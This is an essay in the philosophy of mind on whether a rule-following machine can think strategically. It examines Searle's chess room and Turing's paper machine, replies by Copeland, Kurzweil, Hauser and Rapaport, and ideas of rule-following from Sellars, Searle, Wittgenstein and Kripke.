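# Can a Rule-Following Machine Think Strategically? Intention, Awareness of the Rules, Weighing Options and Bluffing

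## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Strategic thought is the mental activity of choosing a move for its expected effects, given what another player may do. Chess players do it, and so do poker players, generals and people haggling over a used car. Computer programs now beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, but philosophers disagree about whether the programs think strategically. Some say they do, perhaps better than people. Others say the programs only follow rules, and that the programmers did whatever thinking went into the moves.

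The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) gave the sceptical view its best-known form. In April 1999 he reviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Two years earlier, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Searle suspected that the public thought both players were doing the same sort of thing internally and that Deep Blue was just better at it. He called this a total misunderstanding. In his description, Kasparov was consciously looking at the board and working out his next move, with an overall strategy in mind and no doubt some stray thoughts about earlier matches and what defeat would mean. Searle wrote that there was "nothing remotely like it" inside Deep Blue.

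Kurzweil protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had never offered Deep Blue as evidence of superior machine intelligence, and had discussed it to compare how humans and machines approach chess. Searle's contrast between the two players does not depend on who was right about the book.

### Deep Blue and the chess room

On Searle's account, Deep Blue did a great deal of counting. It could examine 200 million positions per second. According to the press reports he relied on, it followed possible continuations to a depth of twelve levels (a White move, a Black reply, and so on), and in some positions as far as forty moves. Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), puts the usual limit at fourteen turns and adds that 256 processors worked in parallel. Searle estimates that a good human player might calculate a few hundred positions at most.

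Counting positions isn't enough to choose a move, so the programmers also had to design what Searle calls a scoring function, a formula that gives a number to each position at the end of a line of play. The number is low if the machine has lost its queen and high if it has taken the opponent's. The mobility of the pieces and the placing of the pawns also count. IBM kept the details secret but claimed to use about 8,000 factors. The machine then uses the numbers for the final positions to work out numbers for the earlier ones, and selects the symbol for the move that leads to the highest number. Searle says the machine doesn't know at any point that its symbols represent chess pieces. The programmers use them that way, but could have used the same symbols to represent baseball plays or dance steps.

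Searle presented a thought experiment, the Chess Room Argument, in The New York Review of Books for readers still tempted to say that the computer understands chess. A man who does not know how to play chess is locked in a room and given symbols that mean nothing to him. He does not know that they represent chess positions. Like a computer running a program, he follows a book of instructions to find out which symbols to hand back, and he does not understand those either. If the instructions are well written, he will win games. People outside will say that he understands chess and plays it well, but they will be wrong, because he understands nothing of chess. Searle concludes that if the man does not understand chess by running the program, no other computer does "solely on that basis".

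The chess room is a variation on Searle's 1980 Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a book of instructions. Critics of both most often reply that the man is only one part of the system that plays the chess or answers the questions.

The words "solely on that basis" limit the conclusion. Searle denies that running a program is enough for thinking, but he does not rule out thinking machines. He calls the brain a biological machine and has no objection in principle to an artificial system that would duplicate its power to cause consciousness. In the claim that "a machine" cannot think strategically, "a machine" therefore means a computer considered only as something that runs a program.

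### Turing's paper machine

Half a century before Searle's review, the British mathematician Alan Turing had already put a person in the place of a chess-playing computer. "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, describes what he called a paper machine, a man who carries out written rules with paper, pencil and rubber. Few electronic computers existed at the time, and a paper machine let Turing try out a program without one.

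Turing used it for two purposes in the report. One was to answer people who said that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its creator's. He compared this to giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. A teacher knows roughly what the pupil may do but does not foresee the details, and Turing thought that chess-playing paper machines already put their designers in that position to a small degree. He wrote that playing against one gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

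The other purpose was an experiment with three people. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates the paper machine. C sits in a separate room, plays against either A or the machine by passing moves back and forth, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing says he had carried out a less idealised version himself. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, reads this as a prototype of the Turing test, Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person. Turing headed the passage "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He argued there that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends partly on us, and that an observer who has found out the rules of its behaviour feels little temptation to see any.

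Turing also published a set of such rules in a 1953 essay on chess. A pawn counted 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. The operator had to consider every move for White and every reply, follow captures further, and choose the move that promised the best ratio of White's material to Black's. Positional points settled ties. *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"*, a 2017 preprint, puts the time at more than half an hour per move when Turing did the calculations himself. In the game that Turing recorded, a weak player checkmated the machine on move 29. Turing called the system a caricature of his own play.

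The paper machine and the chess room are nearly the same device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Turing's version among the forerunners of Searle's and points out that the operator need not know that the strings of letters and numbers are chess moves. Turing preferred an operator who was both a mathematician and a chess player, but only so that the work would go fairly fast. The larger difference is that Turing puts the reader in the position of C, who sees moves arrive and has to guess their source, while Searle puts the reader inside the room with the book.

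### The argument in full

With the pieces that Searle and others supply, one can set out the claim that machines do not think strategically as an argument. Strategic thought, it begins, requires four things of a player:

1. Intention: the player aims at something, such as winning, and makes its moves for the sake of that aim.
2. Awareness: the player knows the rules of the game and knows what the symbols it handles represent.
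3. Weighing: the player considers several options and chooses between them.
4. Guessing what is hidden: the player can form a view of what an opponent conceals, and so suspect a bluff.

The argument continues that a machine only follows rules and therefore does not think strategically. People who make this argument often leave unstated the assumption that following rules does not by itself meet all four conditions. If a machine lacks even one, the conclusion follows, so someone who rejects the argument has to show, for each condition, either that a machine meets it or that strategic thought does not need it.

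Searle did not draw up this list. Of its conditions, he states the awareness condition most plainly, in The New York Review of Books and again when Watson, another IBM program, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Warthen, in *Just FYI*, reproduces the passage, in which Searle sums up his case as "Symbols are not meanings."

The picture of Kasparov studying the position implies something like the weighing condition, though Searle never explicitly says that strategy requires it. A related idea appears in the work of the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguishes reckoning, the outcome of a sequence of calculations, from judgement, deliberate thought guided by ethical commitments. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* reports that Smith classes chess programs as reckoning. Judgement in his sense requires much more than comparing two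 moves.

The clearest statement about intention comes from Searle's later writing. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as saying that supposedly superintelligent computers have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle was arguing against the fear that such machines might set out to destroy humanity. The remark was not about games, but if it is true of those machines, it also applies to Deep Blue.

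The condition about hidden things has no basis in the 1999 review. Searle says there that chess is a trivial game from the point of view of mathematical game theory, because each side has perfect information and can see every piece. A chess player may keep a plan private, but everything needed to work out the best move is on the board. A bluff requires something that one player knows and the other does not. In poker, a player with a weak hand can bet as though it were strong, and the opponent has to decide whether to believe the bet without seeing the cards. Testing this condition therefore requires games such as poker, and Kasparov's match provides no evidence about it.

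### Three things called "rules"

"A machine only follows rules" could mean several things, because people use "rules" to mean the rules of a game, a program's instructions or a strategy. Noughts and crosses is small enough to show all three at once.

Under the rules of the game, two players take turns marking an empty square on a grid of nine. Three marks in a line win, and a full grid without one is a draw. If the squares are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, and X holds 1 and 2 while O holds 5 and 9, then X may legally move to 3, 4, 6, 7 or 8. The rules contain no advice about which of these to choose, even though 3 wins at once.

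In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation they could face. A good strategy for X includes the entry "in this position, play 3". "Always take the empty square with the lowest number" is a poor strategy, but it still counts as one because it covers every position. A strategy in this sense doesn't have to involve thought, so even a written list of moves can be one.

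Program instructions are the steps a machine follows to produce its output. One program might find the line XX--O---O in a stored list and print the number beside it. Another might try each empty square in turn and print the number of the first one that completes a row. Neither program needs to contain the words "game" or "win". Both print 3 in this position, and if they also agree in every other position, they carry out the same strategy with different instructions.

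A machine can follow its program's instructions and still break the rules of the game. If a programmer has put a wrong number in the stored list, the machine may carry out its instructions exactly and mark a square that is already full. In his 1953 essay, Turing made a related distinction between whether a machine could obey the rules of chess, by playing random legal moves, and whether it could play a reasonably good game. The "rule book" in Searle's chess room contains program instructions, which the man obeys without having been told the rules of chess.

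### Four kinds of player

Machines that play games differ a good deal in how they arrive at a move, and the argument may fit some better than others.

A lookup table is a stored list that gives a ready-made move for every position. A patient person can write one for noughts and crosses. A table for chess would be finite but far too large to build, so it exists only in thought experiments. Searle's man looks up what to do in a book, which could be a lookup table but could equally contain instructions for a long calculation, since Searle equates the book with the program.

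A search program generates possible continuations, scores them, and picks the move with the best result. Deep Blue worked this way, and so did Turing's paper machine, which made at most two moves an hour.

A self-trained network is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, that has learned to play from the results of games against itself. According to *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* in the London Review of Books, neural networks generally learn by repeatedly changing the weight given to each piece of information until the network's output matches a target. No programmer writes down which positions are good. Searle argued that this made no difference because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

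A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can play a game described to it in words or notation, although it wasn't built to play games. In *Intelligence. And What Computers Still Can't Do*, Landgrebe and Smith apply a version of the awareness condition to language models. They say that these systems model the most frequent patterns in their training text and "know nothing about the world in which we live".

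All four could play the same moves at noughts and crosses, and an opponent who saw only the moves could not tell them apart. The claim is about the mental operations that are supposed to lie behind the moves, and Searle concedes that a machine can produce the behaviour. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that a computer beating the world champion matters no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would matter to human football. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this way of arguing back to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until people could walk into it as into a mill. Leibniz said they would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. The encyclopedia adds that a visitor to a brain enlarged in the same way would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitters.

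## Does the chess room show that a program cannot understand chess?

Most of Searle's critics grant that the man in the chess room understands nothing about chess, but they object to what Searle concludes from this about computers. His conclusion matters for the awareness condition on strategic thought, because a player that has no idea its symbols are about chess can't be choosing moves for their effect on an opponent.

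One can set out Searle's reasoning in four steps:

1. The man carries out every instruction in the chess program.
2. He does not come to understand chess by doing so.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
4. So no computer understands chess solely by running the program.

Searle stated the idea behind step 3 in a 1999 summary of the Chinese room: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

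The word "solely" allows for a computer that understands chess because of its program together with something else, such as a body, a history of learning, or hardware that works like a brain. To conclude that Deep Blue understood nothing, Searle has to add that it had nothing besides its program that could produce understanding. He does so in The New York Review of Books, where he says that engineers design computers to manipulate symbols, not to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness.

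Kurzweil, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, called the reasoning circular. Searle had written that the man "is just a computer", and Kurzweil took this to be Searle's reason for saying that the man doesn't understand, which would mean Searle had assumed what he set out to prove. Searle replied that he in fact doesn't understand Chinese and could not learn it by carrying out a program. That seems a good answer, because step 2 rests on what the man could tell us about himself and needs no theory of computers. Step 3 is harder to defend.

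### Is the man the right one to ask?

Critics who give the systems reply say that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system, not just in the man. The system also includes the book and all the notes he makes while using it. In the chess room, those notes would record the current position, the lines of play already examined and their scores. The book would contain whatever information the program has about the value of a queen or a passed pawn. The man need not remember any of this from one minute to the next, so it is hardly surprising that he can't explain the moves.

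Kurzweil gives a version of this reply in his letter. He compares the man to a central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions, and says that the understanding is spread across the program and the notes. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he writes. He returned to the subject in a 2002 essay, "Locked in His Chinese Room". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later view is that the man only implements the program, and that a system that seems able to understand Chinese would have to understand it.

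That last claim is weaker for chess. Kurzweil bases it on the argument that a competent questioner would soon expose anything that didn't understand the language. A Chinese speaker can ask the room about its childhood, or why it finds a joke funny. A chess opponent receives only moves and can't ask the reason for any of them, so a chess room has much less to fake.

Searle was amazed that anyone could credit a room with understanding. A 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, answering his review of the anthology *The Mind's I*, said he had misunderstood the systems reply, which depends on a distinction between levels. The man handles slips of paper at one level, and any understanding of Chinese would be at another, much as a person understands a sentence but a single brain cell does not.

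One of Searle's two answers, which he gave to Kurzweil, is that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole computer has no way either. This may be true, but it changes the argument. The man's ignorance was supposed to show that running a program doesn't produce understanding. Now Searle relies on a general principle that rules for handling symbols can't supply their meaning. The chess room doesn't prove this principle, because the man can report only on himself, and anyone who already accepts the principle doesn't need the chess room.

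His other, more ingenious answer, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, is to let the man "internalize" the system by memorising it. Suppose the chess player's book is short enough to learn by heart. The man leaves the room and does all the calculations in his head, so the whole system is now in him. He still doesn't know that he is playing chess. Searle concludes that the system can't understand either, since it is just a part of the man.

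### What is false of the whole may be true of a part

Copeland gives the most exact criticism of this reasoning in his 1993 paper *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*. He starts with the original Chinese room, and argues that Searle's premise is about the man while his conclusion is about the system that contains the man, and nothing connects the two. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never done so.

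Supporters of the systems reply claim that the system understands, and Searle complained that they merely assume this. Copeland doesn't make that claim, and he thinks the story-answering program Searle originally had in mind, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, did not understand its stories. He argues only that the man's failure to understand does not entail the system's failure. One can accept this and still suspect that no chess program has ever understood anything.

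The man on the park bench seems to close the gap in the argument, because he now contains the system. Copeland points out that the repaired argument needs the further premise that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Searle gives no reason to believe this, and Copeland offers a counterexample. In it, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex without harming his other faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. It receives formulas through wires, and the man watches the proofs appear on a screen but doesn't understand them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't.

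Searle could reply that the kidnapped man can prove theorems but doesn't know it. That reply rejects the man's sincere denial, and the chess room depends on accepting the same kind of denial, so Searle can't make it without also losing step 2 of his own argument. Copeland gives a less gruesome example in a later paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, but most of us could not solve one on paper.

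Unlike the kidnapped man and the cricketer, the man on the bench performs every step consciously and deliberately. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could produce an understanding that the person doing it is never conscious of. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), thought the case quite ordinary, because a man who has memorised the rules would be running an interpreter, as computers do all the time. An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program, and the two can have very different abilities. An interpreter that runs a chess program need not contain anything about chess. McCarthy's comparison explains how the man could attend to every step without learning what the steps accomplish together. It doesn't show that the memorised program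 understands chess, so it leaves Penrose's doubt unresolved.

Some philosophers say that a running program could create a separate mind, which belongs neither to the man nor to the system as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. One of its defenders, David Cole, imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Neither set of answers describes the man, so if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody else. The argument is weaker for chess, because moves do not describe a player's life, and a room running two chess programs might show only two styles of play.

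Whichever reply one prefers, the scale of the work is a reason to distrust first impressions of the room. If the man took one minute over each position, he would need about 380 years to get through what Deep Blue searched in one second. Searle never claimed that anyone could do this, and says his example only illustrates that symbol manipulation does not amount to meaning, however much of it there is. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered him in *Scientific American* in 1990 with a story about a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. He sees no light and decides that James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which light is an electromagnetic wave, must be false. The theory is correct, but he is waving the magnet far too slowly to make visible light. The Churchlands thought that our sense of what is obvious is a poor guide to such complicated systems, though they did not think that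 the Chinese room understood Chinese.

### Do neural networks escape the argument?

The chess room contains a man with a rule book, which resembles Deep Blue more than it resembles a neural network. A neural network consists of simple units. In Copeland's example, a unit receives signals along three connections with weights, or strengths, of 1, 2 and 3. If all three are active, the total input is 6, and the unit switches on if that reaches its threshold. If the middle connection had a weight of −2, the total would be 2.

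Searle argues that a symbol-manipulating machine can compute whatever a network can, so if the machine doesn't understand, the network doesn't either. His claim about what the machine can compute rests on the Church–Turing thesis, which he describes in The New York Review of Books as the idea that a Turing machine, an idealised symbol-manipulating computer, can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution.

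The inference would work if understanding depended only on which output goes with which input, but Searle himself can't accept that. A program that always chose the move Kasparov would choose would compute the same function from positions to moves as he does, yet Searle would say that only Kasparov understands chess. If those two can differ in understanding, so could a network and a symbol-manipulating machine that produce the same outputs. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle the question, because it is about which problems machines can solve, not whether understanding depends on how they solve them.

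Copeland finds a similar problem in Searle's earlier attacks on networks. In one, Searle replaces the room with a gym full of people who speak only English and do the work of the network's units and connections. Copeland adds that the players hand each other green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red ones for signals that inhibit it. No player understands Chinese, and Searle concludes that the network they imitate doesn't either. Inferring that the whole gym doesn't understand Chinese because no player does repeats the earlier mistake. The step from the gym to the real network is also doubtful, because the gym simulates the network, and Searle has often warned that a simulation may lack the powers of the thing it simulates. If so, the gym's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence that the network fails to understand it.

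Copeland allows one exception, because a sufficiently exact simulation of a computation is that computation. If a network understood something purely because of what it computes, an exact copy in the gym would understand it too. He doubts that people with tokens could exactly copy a network large enough to converse in Chinese, which might have a thousand million million connections. Chess networks are far smaller, so this doubt is weaker for them. But Searle would still have to show that the gym as a whole understands nothing, which he can't do by questioning the players.

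Searle could say instead that computation is never enough for understanding, and that this includes the computation networks do. That is consistent, but it makes the case against networks no stronger than the case against programs in general. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark agree with Searle about rule-based programs like Schank's but disagree with him about networks, because they think the kind of processing matters. Someone who shares their view could deny that Deep Blue understands chess and leave the question open for a self-trained network.

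### Simulated digestion and simulated chess

Searle's warning about simulation is one of his two main supports for the chess room argument. In The New York Review of Books, he says that nobody would stuff a pizza into a computer running a perfect simulation of digestion and expect the machine to digest it. In his view, a program likewise models conscious thought without having its effects.

Kurzweil answered that he meant something else, a "functionally equivalent re-creation". A properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and he proposed to re-create the powers of the brain in the same way. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that "functionally equivalent" obscures the distinction at issue. His pocket calculator is equivalent to him, or better, at answering arithmetic problems, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while solving them. Searle's reply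 is fair, though limited, because anyone who says that a machine does the same as a chess player has to specify whether they mean the same moves or the same thinking.

Chess itself differs from digestion, though. A simulated meal leaves the pizza whole, but a simulated game of chess, played to the end under the rules, is a game of chess. The rules concern only positions and moves, so games played by post, on screens or in people's heads are all real games. If a computer supplies the moves for one side, the players still produce a legal sequence of moves, which may still end in checkmate. Similarly, a machine that simulates adding 5 and 7 and arrives at 12 has produced the actual sum.

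The question is then whether understanding is like chess, where a simulation is the real thing, or like digestion, where it isn't. Searle thinks it is like digestion, because he takes consciousness to depend on the brain's causal powers. Functionalists define mental states by what they do in a system rather than by what the system is made of, so they think understanding is like chess. The pizza example illustrates Searle's view, but functionalists can accept it without giving up their own.

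The game could be real without the computer being a player in the full sense. Searle wrote that Kasparov "was, quite literally, playing chess", and that his real opponents were a team of engineers and programmers. A mechanical arm that moves pieces for an absent grandmaster takes part in a real game without being anybody's opponent. But no grandmaster was sending Deep Blue its moves, and the engineers didn't know what it would play until it produced each move.

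### Who decides what a machine is doing?

Searle's other main support is a distinction between intrinsic, or observer-independent, features, which exist whatever anyone thinks, and observer-relative features, which depend on people's attitudes. He gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind. A banknote has its chemical composition regardless of us, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle puts football games in the same group as money, and chess games surely belong there too. The 1997 match was therefore a chess match because the people involved treated it as one, whatever was happening inside Deep Blue.

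Searle can therefore agree that the machine played a real game and won it. In The New York Review of Books, he even agrees that it has "more intelligence" than Kasparov in an observer-relative sense, because it gets better results. But he says it has no intelligence in the psychological sense, the sense in which he considers himself more intelligent than his dog. In his view, understanding chess is a fact about the player that doesn't depend on how spectators describe the player.

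He also classes computation as observer-relative, which is more contentious. A calculator, he says, is intrinsically a circuit with rapidly changing voltages, and it computes 2 + 2 only because we interpret it that way. If he is right, whether a machine is running a chess program at all depends on its users. Nobody would expect an intrinsic mental state to result solely from how other people interpret a circuit, so Searle's conclusion would follow without the chess room. Someone who thinks that a machine's computing is as much a fact about the machine as its voltages will reject the classification, and the chess room gives them no reason to accept it.

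### A pocket calculator that thinks

Searle and Kurzweil both assume that thinking is something grand. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) prints an exchange from a 1991 philosophy meeting in Chicago that starts from a much humbler activity, calculating. Larry Hauser argues that calculating is thinking and that his pocket calculator, which he calls Cal, calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people accept both premises but dislike the conclusion.

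Hauser considers features that thinking might require and Cal might lack, such as consciousness or a will of its own. He applies each proposed requirement to people as strictly as to machines. If consciousness is the standard, he says, I can verify it only in my own case, and would have to doubt whether my neighbours think. Searle's 1980 answer to this kind of argument is that the question is what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. Both points seem sound. Hauser shows that we don't in practice check for consciousness before saying that someone is adding, but this doesn't tell us what adding involves.

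Hauser finds it harder to answer the objection that a thinker needs many connected abilities, while Cal can only do arithmetic. He responds with the example of a laptop called Sparky, programmed to do sums by the same procedure as Cal. Sparky can also do other things, but it would be odd to say that for this reason alone Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't. The two machines share an algorithm as well as a function, which is a much better reason to treat them alike than the matching outputs in Searle's argument about networks.

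William Rapaport, a computer scientist, replies that Hauser is right in one sense of "thinking" and wrong in another. Cal thinks in the minimal sense, which requires at least one mental ability, but falls far short of the maximal sense, which requires all or most of them. Rapaport says that Cal cannot set its own problems or interpret its own answers, and can't reasonably be said to know what adding is. He believes that a suitably programmed computer could do these things.

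Rapaport also describes a person who never learned to add but has instructions for using a calculator. When he presses the buttons, he is adding, though he can truthfully say that he doesn't know how to add. The man in the chess room is in much the same position. One can say that he is working out chess moves, since he follows a procedure for doing so, but that he doesn't understand chess. A chess program might likewise think in Hauser and Rapaport's minimal sense without having any idea what a game is. Whether that would be enough for strategic thought depends on how many of the four conditions strategic thought requires, which neither Hauser's syllogism nor Searle's room can establish.

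Winning does not by itself prove that whoever delivers the moves understands them, and this part of Searle's argument survives its critics. But the thought experiment doesn't prove that understanding is absent from the system as a whole, or from every machine that runs a chess program. In The New York Review of Books, Searle asks whether he can prove that a computer is not conscious and answers "Of course not", adding that he can't prove it of his chair either. He considers the idea that either is conscious out of the question "for purely neurobiological reasons". The thought experiment can't supply those reasons, which would have to come from the study of brains.

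## Does a machine follow rules, or only behave as they prescribe?

Those who argue that machines cannot think strategically credit them only with the ability to follow rules. Some philosophers, including Searle, deny machines even that ability, although Searle's chess room presents a computer as something that works through a rule book. Whether he is right depends on what following a rule involves besides behaving as it prescribes.

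A planet conforms to Johannes Kepler's laws by moving around the sun in an ellipse, but it doesn't follow them. It would move the same way if nobody had formulated the laws, and if astronomers saw it depart from them, they would look for something the laws had left out. When a chess player breaks a rule by moving a bishop along a rank, however, people correct the player rather than revise the rule.

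Conforming to a rule means behaving as it prescribes, for whatever cause, while following it also requires behaving that way because the rule prescribes it. A toddler who happens to put a knight down on a legal square conforms to the rules of chess but doesn't follow them, unlike a player who puts it there because knights move that way.

### Patterns without an intention

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a case between these two in his 1954 paper "Some Reflections on Language Games". He started from a puzzle. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would have to understand the rules first. But the rules are themselves sentences, so the learner would already need to know a language, and would have had to learn that one by obeying further rules.

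Sellars rejected the assumption that behaviour either fits a set of rules by accident or comes from an intention to do what they require. A bee returning from a field of clover performs a dance that directs other bees to the food. It doesn't intend to produce a dance of that shape, but the shape is no accident. Bees that danced this way helped their colonies to survive, so the pattern as a whole helps to explain why each wiggle occurs. Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed.

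Learning can produce the same result within one lifetime. *Sellars on Following a Rule*, a blog post, quotes Sellars's 1974 definition, in which reinforcement builds up the tendency to produce a pattern and extinguishes the tendency to depart from it. A self-trained network fits this definition well. Training strengthens whatever led to wins, so the network makes a strong move partly because similar moves won before. A language model trained on records of chess games tends to produce legal moves because nearly all the recorded moves were legal. Lookup tables and search programs don't conform to the rules by luck either, because people wrote the pattern into them.

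According to the blog post, Sellars shows that following a rule does not require intentionality, the property of being about something. This claim goes further than his distinction, because he reserved the word "obeying" for behaviour that involves some grasp of the rule, which the bee in his example lacks.

### What Searle asks of a rule-follower

Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, distinguishes behaviour that a rule guides from behaviour that it merely describes. His example of guidance is driving in England, where he follows the rule "Drive on the left". The rule's content is part of the cause of what he does, so the rule does more than predict it.

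He lists eight features of such cases. The content of the rule must help cause the behaviour, and must do so while the driver is applying the rule. The rule sets a standard by which the driver succeeds or fails. The driver follows it in one formulation and not another. Someone in a British car who keeps the steering wheel nearest to the centre line will also drive on the left, but that isn't the rule Searle follows. The driver must be able to become conscious of the rule and must have the concepts in it. Following it is normally voluntary, so a driver who knows the rule and wants to obey it still has to act. The rule also leaves room for interpretation and for other considerations, such as a pothole.

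Searle's dog Ludwig is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. A formula about angles, velocity and elasticity would predict where Ludwig jumps, and some theories in cognitive science would imply that he unconsciously applies it. Searle says that the formula describes what Ludwig does, but that Ludwig isn't following it and is trying to get his mouth where the ball will be.

Searle compares computers to a stone falling off a cliff. The stone falls ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so someone with a stopwatch can use it to work out the height of the cliff. The stone then serves as a simple computer, though nothing about it has changed. Searle regards all machine computation as observer-relative, so he says the same of rule-following in thermostats, clocks and chess programs. He had already argued in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984) that computers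 do not follow rules in the sense that people do.

Searle's account has the odd consequence that the man in the chess room follows rules, but if engineers replaced him with a circuit, nothing in the room would. Searle says that a rule for handling meaningless symbols, such as one that permits a person to write "squaggle" after certain other squiggles, is a genuine rule with all eight features. The man therefore genuinely follows the program's instructions. "It only follows rules" is true of him, but Searle would have to reject it as a description of Deep Blue. This does not harm the chess room argument, which needs the computer to have nothing relevant that the man lacks, since the computer here has less than he does.

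Other writers use the phrase more broadly. An effective procedure is the kind of step-by-step method that Turing's idealised machine carries out. Schweizer, who works on cognition and computation at the University of Edinburgh, says a human or a machine can follow the rules of such a procedure "mindlessly", without knowing what the symbols mean. In this usage, the circuit follows its instructions just as the man does.

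The disagreement is partly about a word, but Searle's features mark real differences. The man can get bored, wonder what he is doing and refuse to go on. It is harder to say whether a rule-follower needs all eight features. A chess program plausibly has some of them. Its code for bishops helps to cause its bishop moves as it makes them, and that code states the rule in one of several ways that would give the same moves. Searle doubts that a system could have only a few of the features, because they belong together in the explanation of rational behaviour. The features occur together in people, which is some evidence for his view, but this doesn't show that a machine couldn't have some of them without the others.

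### No rule fixes its own application

Searle assumes that a rule has a definite content, which a person can have in mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) makes this much less obvious. It describes a pupil who has learned to continue series of numbers and has passed his teacher's tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the series "+2" beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers, "But I did go on in the same way." He has understood the instruction as other people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

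Everything the pupil wrote before this point fits both ways of understanding the order, so repeating the examples won't refute him. The teacher no doubt meant him to write 1002, but he probably wasn't thinking of that step when he gave the order, and he can't have thought of every step, since there are infinitely many. Wittgenstein suggests that if the teacher says "I already knew", he means that he would have answered "1002" if someone had asked.

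The teacher could also state the rule more fully, but the pupil might take those words in an unexpected way too. Any interpretation, Wittgenstein writes, "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". The reasoning ends in a paradox. Every action agrees with a rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so nothing would count as obeying or breaking the rule.

Wittgenstein responds to the regress by concluding that there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, which people show when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. Someone who goes by a signpost has learned to react to signposts in a certain way, but that explains only what caused the reaction. Wittgenstein adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. It is impossible that only one person ever obeyed a rule, and only once. He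 also distinguishes obeying a rule from thinking that one obeys it; the two would be the same if the person's own impression were the only standard.

Several of Wittgenstein's examples come from chess. A person who wants to play chess has no doubt about what they want. Chess is the game it is because of all its rules, yet nobody runs through them all when suggesting a game. He asks what connects the suggestion with the rules, and answers that it is the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it. Later in the book he applies the point to intention, saying that without the technique of chess, he could not intend to play it.

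In another example, two members of a tribe that has no games sit at a board and go through the moves of chess, with all the thoughts that chess players usually have. Wittgenstein says an observer would call this playing chess. He then supposes that the two people yell and stamp their feet instead, in a sequence that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess, and asks what right anyone would have to call that a game.

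A chess computer resembles the yelling pair in that its voltages become a game only under a translation. Unlike the pair, it is part of an existing custom, since people translate its output into moves every day, play against it, and would refuse an illegal move. If a shared practice turns conforming to rules into following them, Deep Blue had at least part of what it needed. Wittgenstein leaves open how much of the practice a player has to share. The philosopher John Haugeland would ask that the player be committed to the rules.

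Obeying without thinking doesn't disqualify a machine from following rules. Wittgenstein says that in the end "I obey the rule blindly", meaning that his reasons for taking a rule in one way soon run out and he simply acts. Searle says that he does not follow the rule of the road blindly, but he is making a different point, that he would swerve round an obstacle. If human rule-following rests on trained reactions for which people can give no further reason, a machine's lack of further reasons can't disqualify it.

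### Which function does the machine compute?

Wittgenstein thought that a machine seems to leave no room for such doubts because people treat it as a symbol. They talk as though its construction fixed what it will do and its future movements were already inside it, like objects in a drawer. They forget that its parts may bend, break or melt.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke used the gap between ideal and real machines to argue against functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do. He presented the argument in lectures in 1984, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains it from a transcript. Kripke asks what makes it true that a machine, or a brain, is multiplying.

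No physical machine can give the product of every two numbers, because its storage is limited. Limited storage is enough for adding numbers of any length, since the machine only has to store the digit it carries from one column to the next, but it isn't enough for multiplying them. One might say instead that the machine carries out the program of an ideal machine with unlimited storage, though only imperfectly and only until it stops working. Everything it ever produces will therefore fit other functions too. Burgess calls one of them "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below *N* and zero otherwise, where *N* is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever give the machine numbers large enough for the two functions to differ.

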